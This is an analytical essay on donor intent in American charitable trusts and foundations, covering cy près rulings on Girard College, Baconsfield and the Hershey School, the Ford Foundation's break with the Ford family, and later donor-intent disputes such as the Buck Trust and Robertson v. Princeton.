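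Obeying Girard on this point limits how many children the school can help. Girard College reported an enrolment of 288 in 2021–22, and the estate's accounts for that year show $19.7 million of spending on the college, or about $68,000 per pupil. The day school would have taken 425 children, nearly 50% more, though the board had not checked whether that many eligible children lived close enough to attend. Whether the judges were right depends on how much more a home is worth to a poor child than a long school day. Girard had chosen to provide a home, and the trustees could not show that this had become unworkable.

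### Senator Bacon's park

In 1911 Augustus Bacon, a United States senator from Georgia, wrote a will that left land in Macon to the city once his wife and daughters had died. Justice Douglas (1966) quotes the main terms in *Evans v. Newton*. The land was to become "a park and pleasure ground" for white people, run by a board of seven white managers. Bacon said he had the kindest feelings towards Black people but thought that in social life the two races "should be forever separate". He named the park Baconsfield in memory of his sons.

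Baconsfield covered about 100 acres and was one of the city's largest parks. For years the city admitted only white people, but it later let Black residents in because it believed it could not lawfully run a segregated park. Some of the managers then sued to have the city removed as trustee. Black residents joined the case to oppose them, and some of Bacon's heirs asked for the land back if the managers lost. The city resigned, and a Georgia court appointed three private trustees who could enforce the racial restriction, much as the Orphans' Court had done in Philadelphia.

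The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Georgia courts in *Evans v. Newton*. Douglas accepted that a founder could set up a private school for one race if the state took no part in running it. But he assumed from the court record that the city had swept, watered and patrolled Baconsfield for years, and nothing showed that it had stopped. He also reasoned that parks, like fire and police departments, serve the whole community. Replacing the trustees therefore did not make the park private.

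Justice Byron White agreed with the result but objected that Douglas was guessing about the city's continuing role. He relied instead on a 1905 Georgia statute, passed six years before Bacon made his will, that let donors limit a public park to one race. White argued that ordinary charity law probably required a park trust to serve the whole public, and that by making an exception only for racial limits, the state had involved itself in Bacon's choice. If White was right, Bacon's terms depended on the politics of 1905 as well as his own prejudice.

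After the decision, nobody could run Baconsfield as a whites-only park, but the fate of the land was unsettled. The Georgia Supreme Court held that the trust's "sole purpose" had become impossible and that the trust had ended. In the trial court, Black residents and Georgia's attorney general asked the judge to save the park through cy près, by removing the racial restriction and opening it to everyone. The judge refused because, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Evans v. Abney*, he found that the whites-only rule was an essential and inseparable part of Bacon's plan.

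The refusal followed from the older form of cy près, which required a general charitable intent. The court could drop the racial limit only if Bacon had a general wish to give Macon a park, meaning that in 1911 he would have chosen an integrated park over no park. Otherwise, the gift failed and the land went to his heirs. The Georgia judges decided that he would have preferred no park, and his words about permanent separation supported that conclusion.

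Black residents appealed again. On 26 January 1970, in *Evans v. Abney*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Georgia judgment by five votes to two. The majority opinion, by Justice Hugo Black, held that the Georgia courts had not discriminated, because they had interpreted a will and closing the park took it from white and Black residents alike. Federal judges could stop a state from running a segregated park, but what Bacon had intended was a question of Georgia law. The opinion accepted the loss of such gifts as a consequence of letting the dead control their property.

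Douglas dissented. He argued that returning the land would not achieve the segregation Bacon wanted either, since any business built on it would have to admit people of all races, according to Casebriefs, a study guide for law students. The U.S. government's *Evans v. Abney Memorandum for the United States as Amicus Curiae* also objected that the heirs would benefit from public money, because the federal government had paid for substantial improvements to the park after receiving assurances that it would stay public.

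The heirs sold the land to developers and it became an office park, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Immortality for Foundations Can Pose Big Challenges in Shifting Times* (2010). Bacon therefore got no park, no memorial to his sons and no separation of the races. An integrated Baconsfield would have given him the park and the memorial. The Georgia judges had followed the rule that protects a founder from a use he would have hated, but nobody could use the land as Bacon had wanted either.

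Under the later Pennsylvania statute that judges applied to Girard College in 2014, a court would probably have had to keep Baconsfield, or the proceeds from selling it, in charitable use. The statute directs courts to use cy près to fulfill the donor's charitable intention, "whether it be general or specific", and forbids returning the property to the donor's heirs.

### The Milton Hershey School

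The Milton Hershey School's purpose is lawful, unlike Baconsfield's, and popular, but it is disputed because it may be too small for the school's fortune. Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, and his wife Catherine created a trust for an orphanage for poor white boys. Orphanages later fell out of favour, and restricting admission by race and sex became unacceptable. *Immortality for Foundations*, an opinion article by a critic of perpetual foundations, explains that cy près solved these problems by allowing the orphanage to become a residential school for needy children of any race and either sex.

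The trust's wealth was harder to deal with. The article values the Hershey stock that first funded it at $60 million. By 1999 the trustees had built up a reserve of more than $850 million because the school could not easily spend all the income. The trust was worth more than $8 billion by 2008 and more than $7 billion in 2010, when the school had no plans to grow beyond 2,000 pupils. For a school of that size, $7 billion is about $3.5 million per pupil. A 5 per cent return would provide $175,000 per pupil each year, about four times what Girard College said it was spending per pupil in 2014.

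The trustees once asked the court to let them spend $75 million of the surplus, less than a tenth of the 1999 reserve, on an institute to train teachers of needy children. The school's alumni objected, and the court refused, saying it had to stay close to "the dominant intent of Hershey".

The trustees had a fair case, since the institute would have served poor children and still left the school with more money than it could readily spend. The court also had a sensible reason to refuse. Hershey had paid to house and teach children directly, and the trustees could still do that by admitting more of them. If judges let trustees fund a different kind of work before they have tried expanding the original one, trustees have a reason to let a surplus build up. On this view, the trustees had chosen the school's size and should not have used it as proof that Hershey's purpose had been fulfilled.

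*Immortality for Foundations* argues that Hershey, a shrewd businessman who cared about poor children, would have been unhappy to see so much money do so little. That may be right, but like McLaughlin's remark about Girard, it is a guess about what a dead man would want now, and Hershey might equally have told the school to build more houses. The Capital Research Center, which defends donor intent, has also argued for a "gentle expansion" of the trust's mission.

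In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the trust's controlling stake in the chocolate company, which would have made the school less dependent on a single business. Employees and townspeople protested, mainly because they feared for local jobs and the town's future. The state attorney general won a court order to stop the sale, and the trustees abandoned the plan. Neither side proposed spending the surplus on other children.

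The school has answered its critics by serving more children while staying in the field Hershey chose. In 2020 it announced a $350 million plan for free early-childhood centres in Pennsylvania. The centres take younger children and do not board them, so the plan goes beyond a residential school, but it is closer to the purpose of Hershey's gift than a teacher-training institute would have been.

### How courts use cy près

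Three famous cases cannot show how judges usually treat requests to change charitable trusts. For *Confusing Cy Près* (2023), the law professor Christopher Ryan collected American decisions on such requests. There were more than 1,300 cases between 1820 and 2019, according to a review in Jotwell, a site where academics discuss new legal scholarship. Ryan recorded whether the courts used deviation or cy près, judged whether they had chosen correctly, and tested statistically which features of a case went with a correct choice.

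He found that courts routinely use deviation when they should use cy près and suggested that the Uniform Trust Code is partly to blame. If the judges in the 2014 Girard case had made that mistake and treated boarding as an administrative detail, the trustees would not have needed to show that it had become impracticable.

In a separate historical and empirical study published the same year, Ryan sorted the cases in which courts had considered cy près and tested what made them more likely to grant it. He reported three main results:

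- Courts have gradually become more willing to apply cy près over time.
- They are less likely to apply it when the donor's heirs or a named substitute would receive the property if the trust failed.
- They are much more likely to apply it to public charitable trusts and to trusts for education or medicine, even after allowing for other differences between cases.

Weisbord and de Borja also cite his finding that American courts were ruling on racially restrictive trusts before the Jim Crow era, when southern states wrote segregation into law.

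Macon fits the second result because Bacon's heirs were in court asking for the land. The Hershey and Girard petitions failed although both trusts were educational. These failures do not contradict Ryan, who measured tendencies across many cases. Both schools could also still do what their founders had asked.

However, his results cover only disputes that reached a judge, and trustees with weak cases may never file. A high success rate for medical trusts could mean that judges favour medicine, or that medical trusts more often have strong grounds because treatments change. The finding about confusion also depends on where Ryan draws the line between a trust's purpose and its administration.

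### The Adams gift after two centuries

John Adams's gift of land to Quincy shows how often one donor's terms can end up in court. Adams wanted a Congregational church built of stone "to be taken from the premises", and in his deed he discussed at length the merits of learning Latin, Greek and Hebrew at the school. His terms still governed the schoolhouse after the school closed, so the town needed a judge's approval for new uses. Weisbord and de Borja list court decisions in 1918, 1953, 1972, 2007 and 2014.

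Quincy made the trouble worse by its conduct as trustee. The girls' school that had become the substitute beneficiary sued over the city's investments, and in 2014 Massachusetts's highest court held that the city could not claim governmental immunity because it had given up that defence when it accepted the trust. One judge in the litigation wrote that Adams would "most assuredly, not be pleased" with the previous fifty-seven years. Better investment would have avoided the lawsuit but would not have revived demand for a classical academy.

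Weisbord and de Borja found similar disputes across the country. Some donors' terms offended public policy, as Bacon's did, while others conflicted with a government's later priorities or required more than the gift could pay for. In the remaining cases, the government faced claims that it had mismanaged the gift. They recommend that governments be far more selective about accepting restricted gifts, since refusing one costs less than asking a court to change it later. If Quincy had refused its gift in 1822, it would have avoided more than a century of court cases but would have had to find another way to pay for its stone church.

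## How the Ford family lost control of the Ford Foundation

Henry Ford and his son Edsel left the Ford Foundation an enormous fortune and almost no instructions, unlike the donors in the Philadelphia and Macon cases, who left judges long and exact wills to interpret. Henry's grandson, Henry Ford II, himself signed away the family's control almost thirty years before he resigned from the board in December 1976. He was the last family member on the board, and when he resigned he sent the other trustees a critical letter. Opponents of perpetual foundations still cite the letter as proof that trustees will betray a founder, but writers disagree about whether Henry and Edsel ever had an intent that anyone could betray.

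### A foundation built around a tax bill

Henry Ford disliked foundations. Kienker (2013), in *The Henry Ford*, a dissertation that draws on the family and company archives, describes his disapproval of "alms-giving" and of the endowments that Rockefeller and Carnegie used. He preferred to pay for institutions he could run himself, mainly the Edison Institute, a museum and village of historic buildings in Dearborn, Michigan, and the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. His many opinions about charity qualify Mayer's report that lawyers could not find a single sentence from him about philanthropy, though those opinions did not amount to instructions for a foundation.

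Henry Ford accepted a foundation to reduce his family's inheritance tax. In 1935 Congress raised the tax on estates above $50 million to 70 per cent, while exempting gifts to charity. Several friends of Edsel Ford, then president of Ford Motor Company, had sold controlling stakes in their family businesses to pay inheritance taxes. To avoid this, Edsel and his lawyer, Clifford Longley, divided the company's stock into voting shares (5 per cent) and non-voting shares (95 per cent), all of equal value. The family could then leave 90 per cent of the stock, all of it non-voting, to a foundation and keep the rest, including every voting share. Kienker reports that the plan cut the tax on the family's inheritance from $321 million to about $42 million and kept the company under the family's control.

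The family filed the foundation's articles of incorporation in January 1936, and Edsel gave it $25,000. According to the Ford Foundation's own history, the charter dedicated the money to "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". It named no place, institution or cause. The first trustees were Edsel, Longley and Burt Craig, the company's treasurer. If the family mainly wanted to qualify for the exemption and protect the company, it didn't need a narrower purpose.

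The trustees' early grants were much narrower than the charter. In the first year they gave $935,000 to the Edison Institute and $115,000 to the hospital. Between 1936 and 1943 they gave about $8.6 million, 79 per cent of it to the Institute. Edsel said the foundation would look after the charitable and educational work he did not care to handle personally. He said it would be "on a small scale" and that he did not intend to enlarge it.

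Yet in wills written in 1936, both men left the foundation their non-voting stock, which made a small foundation impossible. Neither left anything directly to the Edison Institute. Kienker argues that they expected the foundation to go on supporting the Institute, but neither Henry's will nor the articles of incorporation clearly stated that wish. Their plan also assumed that Edsel would outlive his father and take charge, but Edsel died in May 1943, aged 49. Within a week, Henry's lawyers amended his will to make his wife Clara the executor, but when he died in April 1947 he had still not told the foundation in writing to support the Institute. Clara, who died in 1950, left the Institute a $4 million endowment in her will, which Henry could also have done.

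### How Henry Ford II gave up control

Henry Ford II became president of the foundation at 25, after his father, Edsel, died. Bequests from the estates of Edsel and Henry Ford later made it the largest philanthropy in the world, and Henry II had to decide what its purpose should be.

In June 1947 the foundation's lawyers recommended keeping its offices in Michigan. They thought it could safely give money to Michigan institutions, to national bodies such as the Red Cross, and to work of general public benefit inside or outside the state. They were concerned because Michigan exempted charities from tax on the grounds that they benefited its residents, and no Michigan court had yet ruled on a similar case. In Kienker's account, the advice was based on tax law rather than on anything Henry or Edsel had asked for. This weakens the later charge that the foundation went against its founders' wishes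 simply by extending its work beyond Detroit.

In 1948 Henry Ford II signed a document giving up the family's control. Martin Morse Wooster, a historian who defends donor intent, writes in *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (Capital Research Center, 2018) that Henry II stayed on as chairman until 1956 and his brother Benson was a trustee, but that they had only two votes on a board of sixteen.

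Henry II gave his reasons in 1952 to the Cox Committee, a congressional investigation of foundations. He testified that with so much money at stake, "it would hardly be right for one family to have the decision" on how to spend it. He had a motive to say this to Congress, since a family that ran a tax-exempt fund full of its own company's stock would have invited suspicion. But he had signed the document four years earlier, so he was at least describing something he had already done.

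Fleishman's *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* quotes a 1973 interview in which Henry II called himself "so stupid as a young kid" for not seeing that he would lose control. He said the family lost it "the minute we started to enlarge the Board after the Gaither Report came out". The 1948 document may have permitted the loss of control that the new board appointments then brought about.

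In 1948 Henry II chose Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, to lead the seven-member committee that wrote the Gaither Report. The committee recommended that the foundation become an international philanthropy and advance human welfare by reducing poverty and promoting democratic values, peace and educational opportunity. Transatlantic Perspectives' *Gaither Report* summarises some of the proposed programmes, including research for policymakers, funding for economics and the social sciences, and visits to the United States by foreign scholars, writers and artists.

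The trustees approved the report unanimously in 1949. (Wooster puts the approval in 1953, the year Gaither became the foundation's president.) If Henry II was right that he enlarged the board only after the report appeared, a board that the family still dominated decided to leave the family's local giving behind, though outsiders carried out the new policy. In the 1973 interview, Henry II said that he had thought the report good at the time and still did.

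The foundation changed quickly under Paul Hoffman, its president from 1950 to 1953. It opened an office in Delhi and began supporting public broadcasting, and in 1953 the trustees decided to base it in New York. According to Kienker's records, the foundation contributed regularly to the museum in Dearborn until 1951, when the Ford Motor Company Fund began giving to it. Henry II had set up the fund in 1949 and financed it from company profits. He seems to have moved support for the museum, one of his grandfather's favourite causes, to a body the company could control, which left the foundation freer to follow the Gaither Report.

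Henry Ford II resigned as chairman on 8 May 1956, according to Automotive History's *May 8, 1956*, but remained a trustee. By then the foundation had begun to sell its Ford Motor stock. An encyclopedia entry, *Ford Foundation*, dates the sales to between 1955 and 1974. While the foundation held only this stock, its income depended on a company that the family ran. The sales tied that income to the stock market as a whole, so the family lost one more source of influence over the foundation.

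### The hospital dispute

In 1973 the family discovered how little influence it had left. The Henry Ford Hospital, which served poor patients in a part of Detroit that had suffered badly since the 1967 riots, needed money. Wooster's account of what followed comes from *The Fords*, a family history by Peter Collier and David Horowitz. Benson Ford asked the foundation for help three times without success. Henry II then asked its president, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to President Johnson. Bundy told him that the foundation's programme did not include hospitals.

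Henry II's wife, Cristina, was angrier. She reminded Bundy that "the old man" had left the foundation three billion dollars and said that he had given it the money "instead of his own children". The rebuke was powerful but inaccurate. Henry Ford had one child, Edsel, who had helped design the plan. Without a foundation, the heirs would not simply have received most of the money, because they would have owed a huge tax bill and would probably have had to give up the company to pay it.

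Robert McNamara, a trustee who had once run Ford Motor Company, eventually persuaded Bundy to change his mind, and the foundation gave the hospital $100 million. Bundy called the grant "terminal", meaning there would be no more. Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit* reports that Henry II later compared getting the money to "pulling teeth". Another trustee replied that Henry should have had to pull teeth, and asked whether any other hospital had received so much.

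The trustee had a point, since the grant was more than eleven times the total that Edsel's board gave to all causes between 1936 and 1943, before adjusting for inflation. In 1969 the foundation had also joined the Ford Motor Company Fund in granting $40 million to the Edison Institute. Trustees who had wholly abandoned the founder's causes would not have given them so much. But the family had to beg for money that Edsel could have approved at a meeting with two colleagues. The dispute is good evidence that the Fords had lost control, but weaker evidence that the trustees had broken any promise to Henry Ford.

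### The resignation letter

When Henry II resigned, the foundation was still recovering from a financial crisis. Winfrey (1977) reported in *mid life crisis at the Ford*, a New York Times feature, that the foundation had been spending $10 million a month more than its income when the stock market fell. Its assets dropped from $3.1 billion to $1.7 billion in twelve months. The trustees considered closing the foundation but decided instead to cut its staff and budget nearly in half, aiming for 370 employees and $100 million a year in grants.

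Henry II sent his letter, dated 11 December 1976, to each of the other trustees, who had not expected it. One of his complaints was that the foundation had half its former income but was still working in as many problem areas as it had a decade or more earlier. He suspected that it was tackling some of them "rather thinly" and therefore not very effectively. Many of the staff agreed, and one programme officer told Winfrey that the foundation ought to have half as many programmes.

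He also thought the foundation had become inward-looking, "particularly among staff people". He believed any large institution might gradually close itself off from outside influences, and he warned against a "not invented here" attitude that would deprive it of new thinking. He complained that the public had only a "blurred" idea of the foundation. All these criticisms could apply to a foundation that followed its founder's wishes.

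The most famous passage concerned capitalism. He wrote that the foundation lived on the dividends of competitive business and was therefore "a creature of capitalism", a statement he thought would shock many professionals in philanthropy. He found it hard to see any recognition of this "in anything the foundation does", and harder still at many of the institutions it funded, particularly the universities. He denied playing the tycoon who thinks every foundation officer is a socialist. He wanted trustees and staff to consider what they owed the economic system, and how the foundation might "strengthen and improve its progenitor". He did not propose a programme in this passage or ask the trustees to cancel one.

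In the letter, he also expressed pride in the foundation, though it had caused him "frustration and sometimes plain irritation", and praised its "magnificent record of achievement". In the passages that Winfrey, Fleishman's critics and later historians have quoted, he does not accuse the trustees of disobeying Henry or Edsel Ford, or mention the hospital.

Newspapers simplified the letter. On 12 January 1977 the New York Times reported the resignation on its front page under a headline in which Henry II urged "Appreciation for Capitalism". Time magazine was more balanced, quoting both his pride and his irritation, but it introduced the letter as an attack from "an unexpected quarter". In May, The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* said he had left because the foundation paid for programmes that did not appreciate American capitalism. It omitted his complaint about spreading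 money too thinly, which Winfrey's feature included a month later.

The letter's most sweeping complaint was about capitalism, but several of its other criticisms were about management. Headline writers turned them all into a battle between a businessman and his ungrateful foundation. That version persuaded John Olin, among other conservative donors, to plan for his own foundation to close.

The letter had little effect inside the foundation. Winfrey found that the staff discussed it widely but did not agree about it, and many officers said that Henry II should have stayed on the board if he felt so strongly. In the annual report, Bundy praised him for broadening the board, which had stopped the trustees from doing only what Henry II liked. The praise was also a reminder that he had chosen the arrangement he was now complaining about.

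### Did the trustees betray anyone?

Fleishman, a law professor at Duke University who defends perpetual foundations, denies that the Ford Foundation departed from donor intent, calling this "logically impossible" because the founders never expressed their intent concretely. In his view, conservatives exploited the resignation to frighten donors away from creating perpetual foundations. He thinks Henry II mainly felt "donor remorse" about losing control, since he had commissioned the Gaither Report, helped choose the foundation's leaders and stayed on the board for decades.

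The documents support Fleishman on the wording. The charter allowed almost any charitable work, and the wills added no limits. Wooster, his main critic, accepts that the foundation began "with no restrictions on what it could do". But a donor's conduct can also show intent. Edsel's description of a small foundation, the seven years of grants to family institutions, and the absence of a separate bequest for the museum all suggest that he and Henry expected local giving to continue. The evidence is thin, but it is enough to make "logically impossible" an exaggeration.

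Fleishman also blurs the difference between Henry II and the donors. Edsel and Henry Ford provided most of the fortune, while Henry II inherited a position on the board. His satisfaction with the Gaither Report doesn't show what the donors would have thought of it, and his regrets in 1973 don't show that they would have shared them. "Donor remorse" is the wrong name for those regrets because he was a trustee regretting his own decisions.

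Wooster argues that Henry Ford's personal giving shows what he valued and intended. Ford gave away $37.6 million in his lifetime, about a third of his income, and the museum, its historic village and the hospital received the most support. Wooster also argues that the hospital dispute was a major reason for the resignation of Ford's grandson.

The first part of this argument is sound, and Kienker's archival figures support it. But it does not follow that Henry Ford wanted the foundation to copy his personal giving forever, and it could not have done so. The Edison Institute ran a deficit of about $1 million in 1950. A 5 per cent return on the $3.1 billion the foundation held in the early 1970s would have been $155 million a year. Even allowing for inflation and generous funding for the hospital, trustees who stuck to the family's causes would soon have had far more income than their purpose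 could use, as Milton Hershey's trustees did.

Wooster's claim about the hospital is harder to judge. The dispute took place three years before the resignation, and the family had eventually won $100 million. Henry II's remark about pulling teeth shows that he still resented the dispute, so it may well have contributed to his decision. But the quoted parts of his letter give other reasons, and he was so frank about those that he had no obvious reason to hide this one. Fleishman quotes the phrase "donor neglect" from an opponent and rejects it, but Wooster presents it as Fleishman's own explanation for the resignation.

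Adam Meyerson, then president of the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors, called the Ford Foundation one of the best examples of "donor neglect." He meant that the founders had failed to specify what they wanted. Fleishman replies that Henry II was anything but neglectful. That is true, but Meyerson was criticizing the founders, and Henry II was not one of them.

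Meyerson's description fits the documents best, except that Henry and Edsel were very careful about control of the company, which mattered most to them. Their lawyers worked out exactly which shares would carry votes and who would receive them. The two men left the use of the foundation's money to a single phrase in the charter.

Even a perfectly obedient steward would have had trouble with that phrase, because a steward can protect a founder's choice from later trustees only if the founder has made one. Under fidelity to the letter, it could have approved the museum, the Delhi office and the grant to the hospital, since all three plausibly served the public welfare. Under fidelity to presumed present wishes, it would have had to guess what Henry Ford, who disliked foundations, would want from the largest one in the world.

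### The foundation without the Fords, and the family's return

The foundation moved further from its origins after 1976. According to its own history, the foundation supported the campaign against apartheid, renewed its work on urban poverty and opened programmes in Russia, China and Vietnam under Franklin Thomas, president from 1979 to 1996. Under his successor, Susan Berresford, it expanded its work on HIV/AIDS and started a large international fellowship programme. Her successor, Luis Ubiñas, added work on climate change and child marriage. All of this fits within the aims of the 1949 Gaither Report, which the foundation still treats as the source of its mission and which gave its trustees guidance they could follow.

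Detroit received little of the foundation's money. *Ford Abandons Detroit* counts just $698,000 in grants to organisations in the city in 2005, while those in Oakland, California, a smaller city, received nearly $5.4 million. In early 2006 the head of the Henry Ford Museum's management said the museum had last received a grant from the foundation in 1973. The article is a hostile critique that uses a striking year, and counting grants by the recipient's address misses any work in Detroit by organisations based elsewhere. Even so, $698,000 was a tiny sum for a foundation of that size.

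Darren Walker, who became president in 2013, set out to repair the foundation's relationship with the family. Detroit declared bankruptcy that year, and the foundation contributed about $125 million to the settlement that helped the city recover. Benjamin Soskis, a historian whose research the foundation has partly funded, describes Walker's approach to the family in Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*. In a 2015 essay, "Toward a New Gospel of Wealth", Walker defended the foundation's new focus on inequality with Henry II's most famous line, that the foundation was a creature of capitalism. He argued that it therefore had a duty to make capitalism work for people outside the richest tenth, with a stronger safety net and fairer opportunities.

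Walker's reading has some support in the text. Henry II asked the foundation to "improve" the economic system as well as strengthen it. But he also wrote that the system was "very probably" worth preserving, and he complained that staff and grant recipients barely recognised what they owed it. He might have accepted a programme to widen the benefits of capitalism and still found the foundation's tone ungrateful. Like the charter's reference to the public welfare, his sentence was broad enough for both Walker and Henry II's conservative admirers to cite confidently in support of their views.

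In 2019 the trustees elected Henry Ford III, a grandson of Henry II and an executive at Ford Motor Company. He was the first Ford on the board since 1976. The foundation's announcement included a tribute to him as "a voice for fairness and equity", and Walker said that his knowledge of the civil rights movement had impressed him. So the board chose a Ford who suited its current work. His election did not restore the family's control, because he has one vote among seventeen trustees.

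Walker and Edsel Ford II, Henry III's father, announced the end of the quarrel in a joint article, *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended* (2024). They admit that the dispute damaged the foundation's reputation and left some of the family feeling alienated from its legacy. They put the foundation's investment in Detroit, the surrounding communities and other Ford institutions at nearly $380 million over about ten years. That is about $38 million a year, or roughly 8 per cent of the $500 million the foundation now grants annually. The reconciliation has restored a connection with Detroit, but local causes receive a much smaller share of the foundation's money than in 1936, when they received nearly all of it.

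Walker and Ford's version of the resignation is also a little convenient, because they emphasise the criticism that a modern foundation can most easily accept. They write that, in the prevailing account, Henry II found the foundation "too imperious and unaccountable". Parts of his letter do read that way, but the 1977 headlines were about capitalism, and Walker and Ford quote the passage on capitalism only for its call to strengthen and improve the system.

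Heather Gerken, a former dean of Yale Law School, succeeded Walker in 2025. The foundation has an endowment of $16 billion, and its trustees come from four continents. Gerken has spent her career on elections and democratic institutions. At a media conference in 2026, she and the president of the Knight Foundation discussed protecting the First Amendment and rebuilding public trust (Ford Foundation, 2026). Democratic values were among the aims of the Gaither Report, so this emphasis continues the course that the trustees set in 1949.

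Political opponents now put more pressure on the foundation than the family does. In October 2025, Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote to ask whether it had given nearly $10 million to Chinese government bodies, as press reports claimed, and how such grants would fit with its tax exemption (Grassley, 2025). In 2021, JD Vance, now vice president, called the Ford and Gates foundations and Harvard's endowment "cancers on American society" and complained that the public was subsidising them (Fortune, 2026). Their objections concern the tax privilege that led the family to create the foundation, and don't depend on what Henry or Edsel Ford wanted.

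## The donor-intent movement since 1977

Henry Ford II's resignation letter changed little at the Ford Foundation, but it alarmed other rich conservatives, including John Olin, who had made his fortune in chemicals and ammunition. According to *Protecting Donor Intent Protects Giving* (Salmon, 2023), a policy paper for the Philanthropy Roundtable, Olin already feared that students and professors were turning against free enterprise. The letter made him think his own foundation might one day fund them. He told his trustees to spend the whole endowment within their working lifetimes, because he wanted only trustees who shared his views to spend his money. Julius Rosenwald had ordered a spend-down for a different reason, to free trustees from a dead donor's rules. Olin died in 1982, and his foundation closed in 2005.

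William Simon, a former Treasury secretary, became president of Olin's foundation in 1977. In his book *A Time for Truth* (1978), he argued that businesses were financing their opponents by giving to universities without asking what the universities taught. Henry II had made a similar complaint in his letter. Simon wanted businesses to support scholars and writers who would defend capitalism. He was mainly telling living donors what to fund, but his argument also gave conservatives a reason to fear drift. If most academics and foundation staff leaned left, as he believed, a foundation they came to control would probably lean left too.

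The movement's standard example of drift is J. Howard Pew, who ran the Sun Oil Company. In 1957 he set up a trust to teach Americans about "the evils of bureaucracy" and the value of free markets. He died in 1971, and his trustees later turned to causes such as climate change and health care reform. Salmon cites one estimate that by 1994 the Pew Charitable Trusts were giving liberal organisations 40 times as much as conservative ones. Pew is a better example than Henry Ford because Pew wrote down what he wanted.

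In response to these worries, the Philanthropy Roundtable helps donors draft founding documents, publishes a regular bulletin on disputes and campaigns for new state laws. The Roundtable's president wrote in its *Tiger's Intent* in 2009 that respect for donor intent is "essential for philanthropic integrity".

### Promises and deterrence

The movement's moral argument is that a charity makes a promise when it accepts a gift on stated terms, and that the donor's death does not cancel it. The argument is strongest when the recipient signed an agreement with measurable terms. In 2001 Michael Moritz gave Ohio State University $30.3 million to endow four law professorships and 30 scholarships a year. Salmon reports that fifteen years later, Moritz's son found that the university had awarded only 12 to 16 scholarships a year. The endowment had shrunk to $21.9 million, and about $3 million of it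 had gone to the university's fundraising operation. Poor investment returns might excuse some of the missing scholarships but would not explain the $3 million.

The argument is weaker for later trustees, who never met the founder. They did accept their posts knowing what the foundation was for, which is something like a promise. But Henry Ford's successors could promise only to serve the "public welfare." A strict duty to keep promises also binds a charity more tightly after the donor dies, because the donor can no longer release it from a promise that has become foolish.

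The movement's practical argument is that broken promises discourage other people from giving. Abbinante had offered this only as a possibility, but Salmon cites two pieces of direct evidence. One is a 2005 Zogby poll in which 53 per cent of Americans said they would "definitely stop giving" to a charity that knowingly used their gift for something else. Salmon says another 26 per cent would "probably" stop, but Martin Morse Wooster's article *The Robertson Foundation Case* (Capital Research Center, 2006) has 36 per cent. Wooster also reports that the Robertson family commissioned the poll while they were suing Princeton University over a gift. People also often tell pollsters they would do things that they would not do.

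The other piece of evidence is better because it measured a choice. Researchers at Washington State University studied donors whose money went to a project they had not selected. When offered a chance to double their donation, 62 per cent of these donors moved to a different charity, compared with 12 per cent of donors whose money had gone where they intended. The donors whose money was redirected felt betrayed, partly because they thought the project they had chosen was morally more urgent.

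The poll and the experiment are good evidence that living donors punish charities that redirect their gifts, but much weaker evidence about foundations. A dead founder cannot stop giving, so a foundation's drift can reduce giving only by deterring other rich people who hear about it. Some of them respond as Olin did and give their money away sooner, which does the public no harm and may even help. The movement's predicted harm occurs only if donors give less in total, which neither the poll nor the experiment measured.

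### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck's bequest to Marin County severely tested the promise because the terms were clear and the money was far more than she had expected. Buck, a doctor's widow, left stock in the Belridge Oil Company. Her will directed the income to the needy of Marin County and to other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. Shell bought Belridge in 1979, which helped raise the gift's value from $10 million to about $400 million.

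Buck had chosen the San Francisco Foundation to distribute the income. It served five counties around San Francisco Bay, of which Marin was the richest. In 1984 it asked a court to apply cy près so that it could spend part of the money in the other four. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen the fortune, and that the money would relieve far more hardship in places such as Oakland. Her choice of a regional foundation was some evidence that she cared about the region.

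Marin County and the state attorney general opposed the request, arguing that Buck had plainly named one county, that Marin had poor and elderly residents too, and that a gift does not fail because its value has grown. They also argued that if trustees could move money whenever the need was greater elsewhere, no local gift would be safe, since some other place is nearly always poorer.

The trial began early in 1986 and lasted about six months. The foundation gave up its role as trustee before the trial ended, and the judge refused to lift the geographic limit. The new Marin Community Foundation took over the money. The court also set aside part of the income for large projects based in Marin that would benefit people elsewhere, including a research institute on ageing. This followed the terms of Buck's will but softened the effect of the limit, since a dementia treatment found in Marin would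 also help patients in Oakland.

The movement could fairly count the case as a victory. The judge applied the law correctly, because the trustees could still spend the money usefully in Marin. But following Buck's instructions meant that poor families in the neighbouring counties went without the money, and she had never had to choose whether $400 million should go to them or to Marin.

### Robertson v. Princeton

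In the Robertson case, the donors set two terms that later conflicted. In 1961, Charles Robertson, a Princeton graduate, and his wife Marie, an heiress to the A&P grocery fortune, gave $35 million in A&P stock to expand the graduate programme of Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School, which taught public and international affairs. They put the stock in a separate corporation, the Robertson Foundation, which existed only to support Princeton. The university chose four of the foundation's seven trustees, and the family chose three.

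The Robertson Foundation's founding certificate stated the aim of strengthening the United States government and its ability to defend freedom, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Interpretations of Robertson Gift Agreement Differ* (2007). The certificate called for a graduate school whose students "may prepare themselves for careers in government service", particularly federal work in international affairs.

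The family thought the gift was meant to supply the federal government with graduates. Its best evidence was a 1962 letter in which Charles and Marie wrote that if substantial numbers of students did not enter government or stay there, the school was failing in its basic purpose, however good the training. In 1972 Charles complained to Princeton's president that only ten of that year's graduates had found federal jobs. The foundation was providing about $1.5 million a year, or $150,000 for each graduate he counted.

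Princeton thought its duty was to run an excellent graduate programme, and it counted careers in nonprofits as public service. It also relied on the control the donors had given it. In *Princeton on donor intent* (2007), the university's vice president, Robert Durkee, pointed out that Charles had told the tax authority in 1970 that Princeton controlled the foundation. Durkee argued that the children were therefore trying to overturn their parents' decision. But Charles wrote in 1979 that he had kept the foundation separate because it needed independent guidance from the family.

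The certificate supports Princeton's position on control, and the word "may" makes it hard to treat a student's later career as a breach. The letters support the family's position about the gift's purpose. Wooster sided with the family but conceded that "grants cannot lock students into careers".

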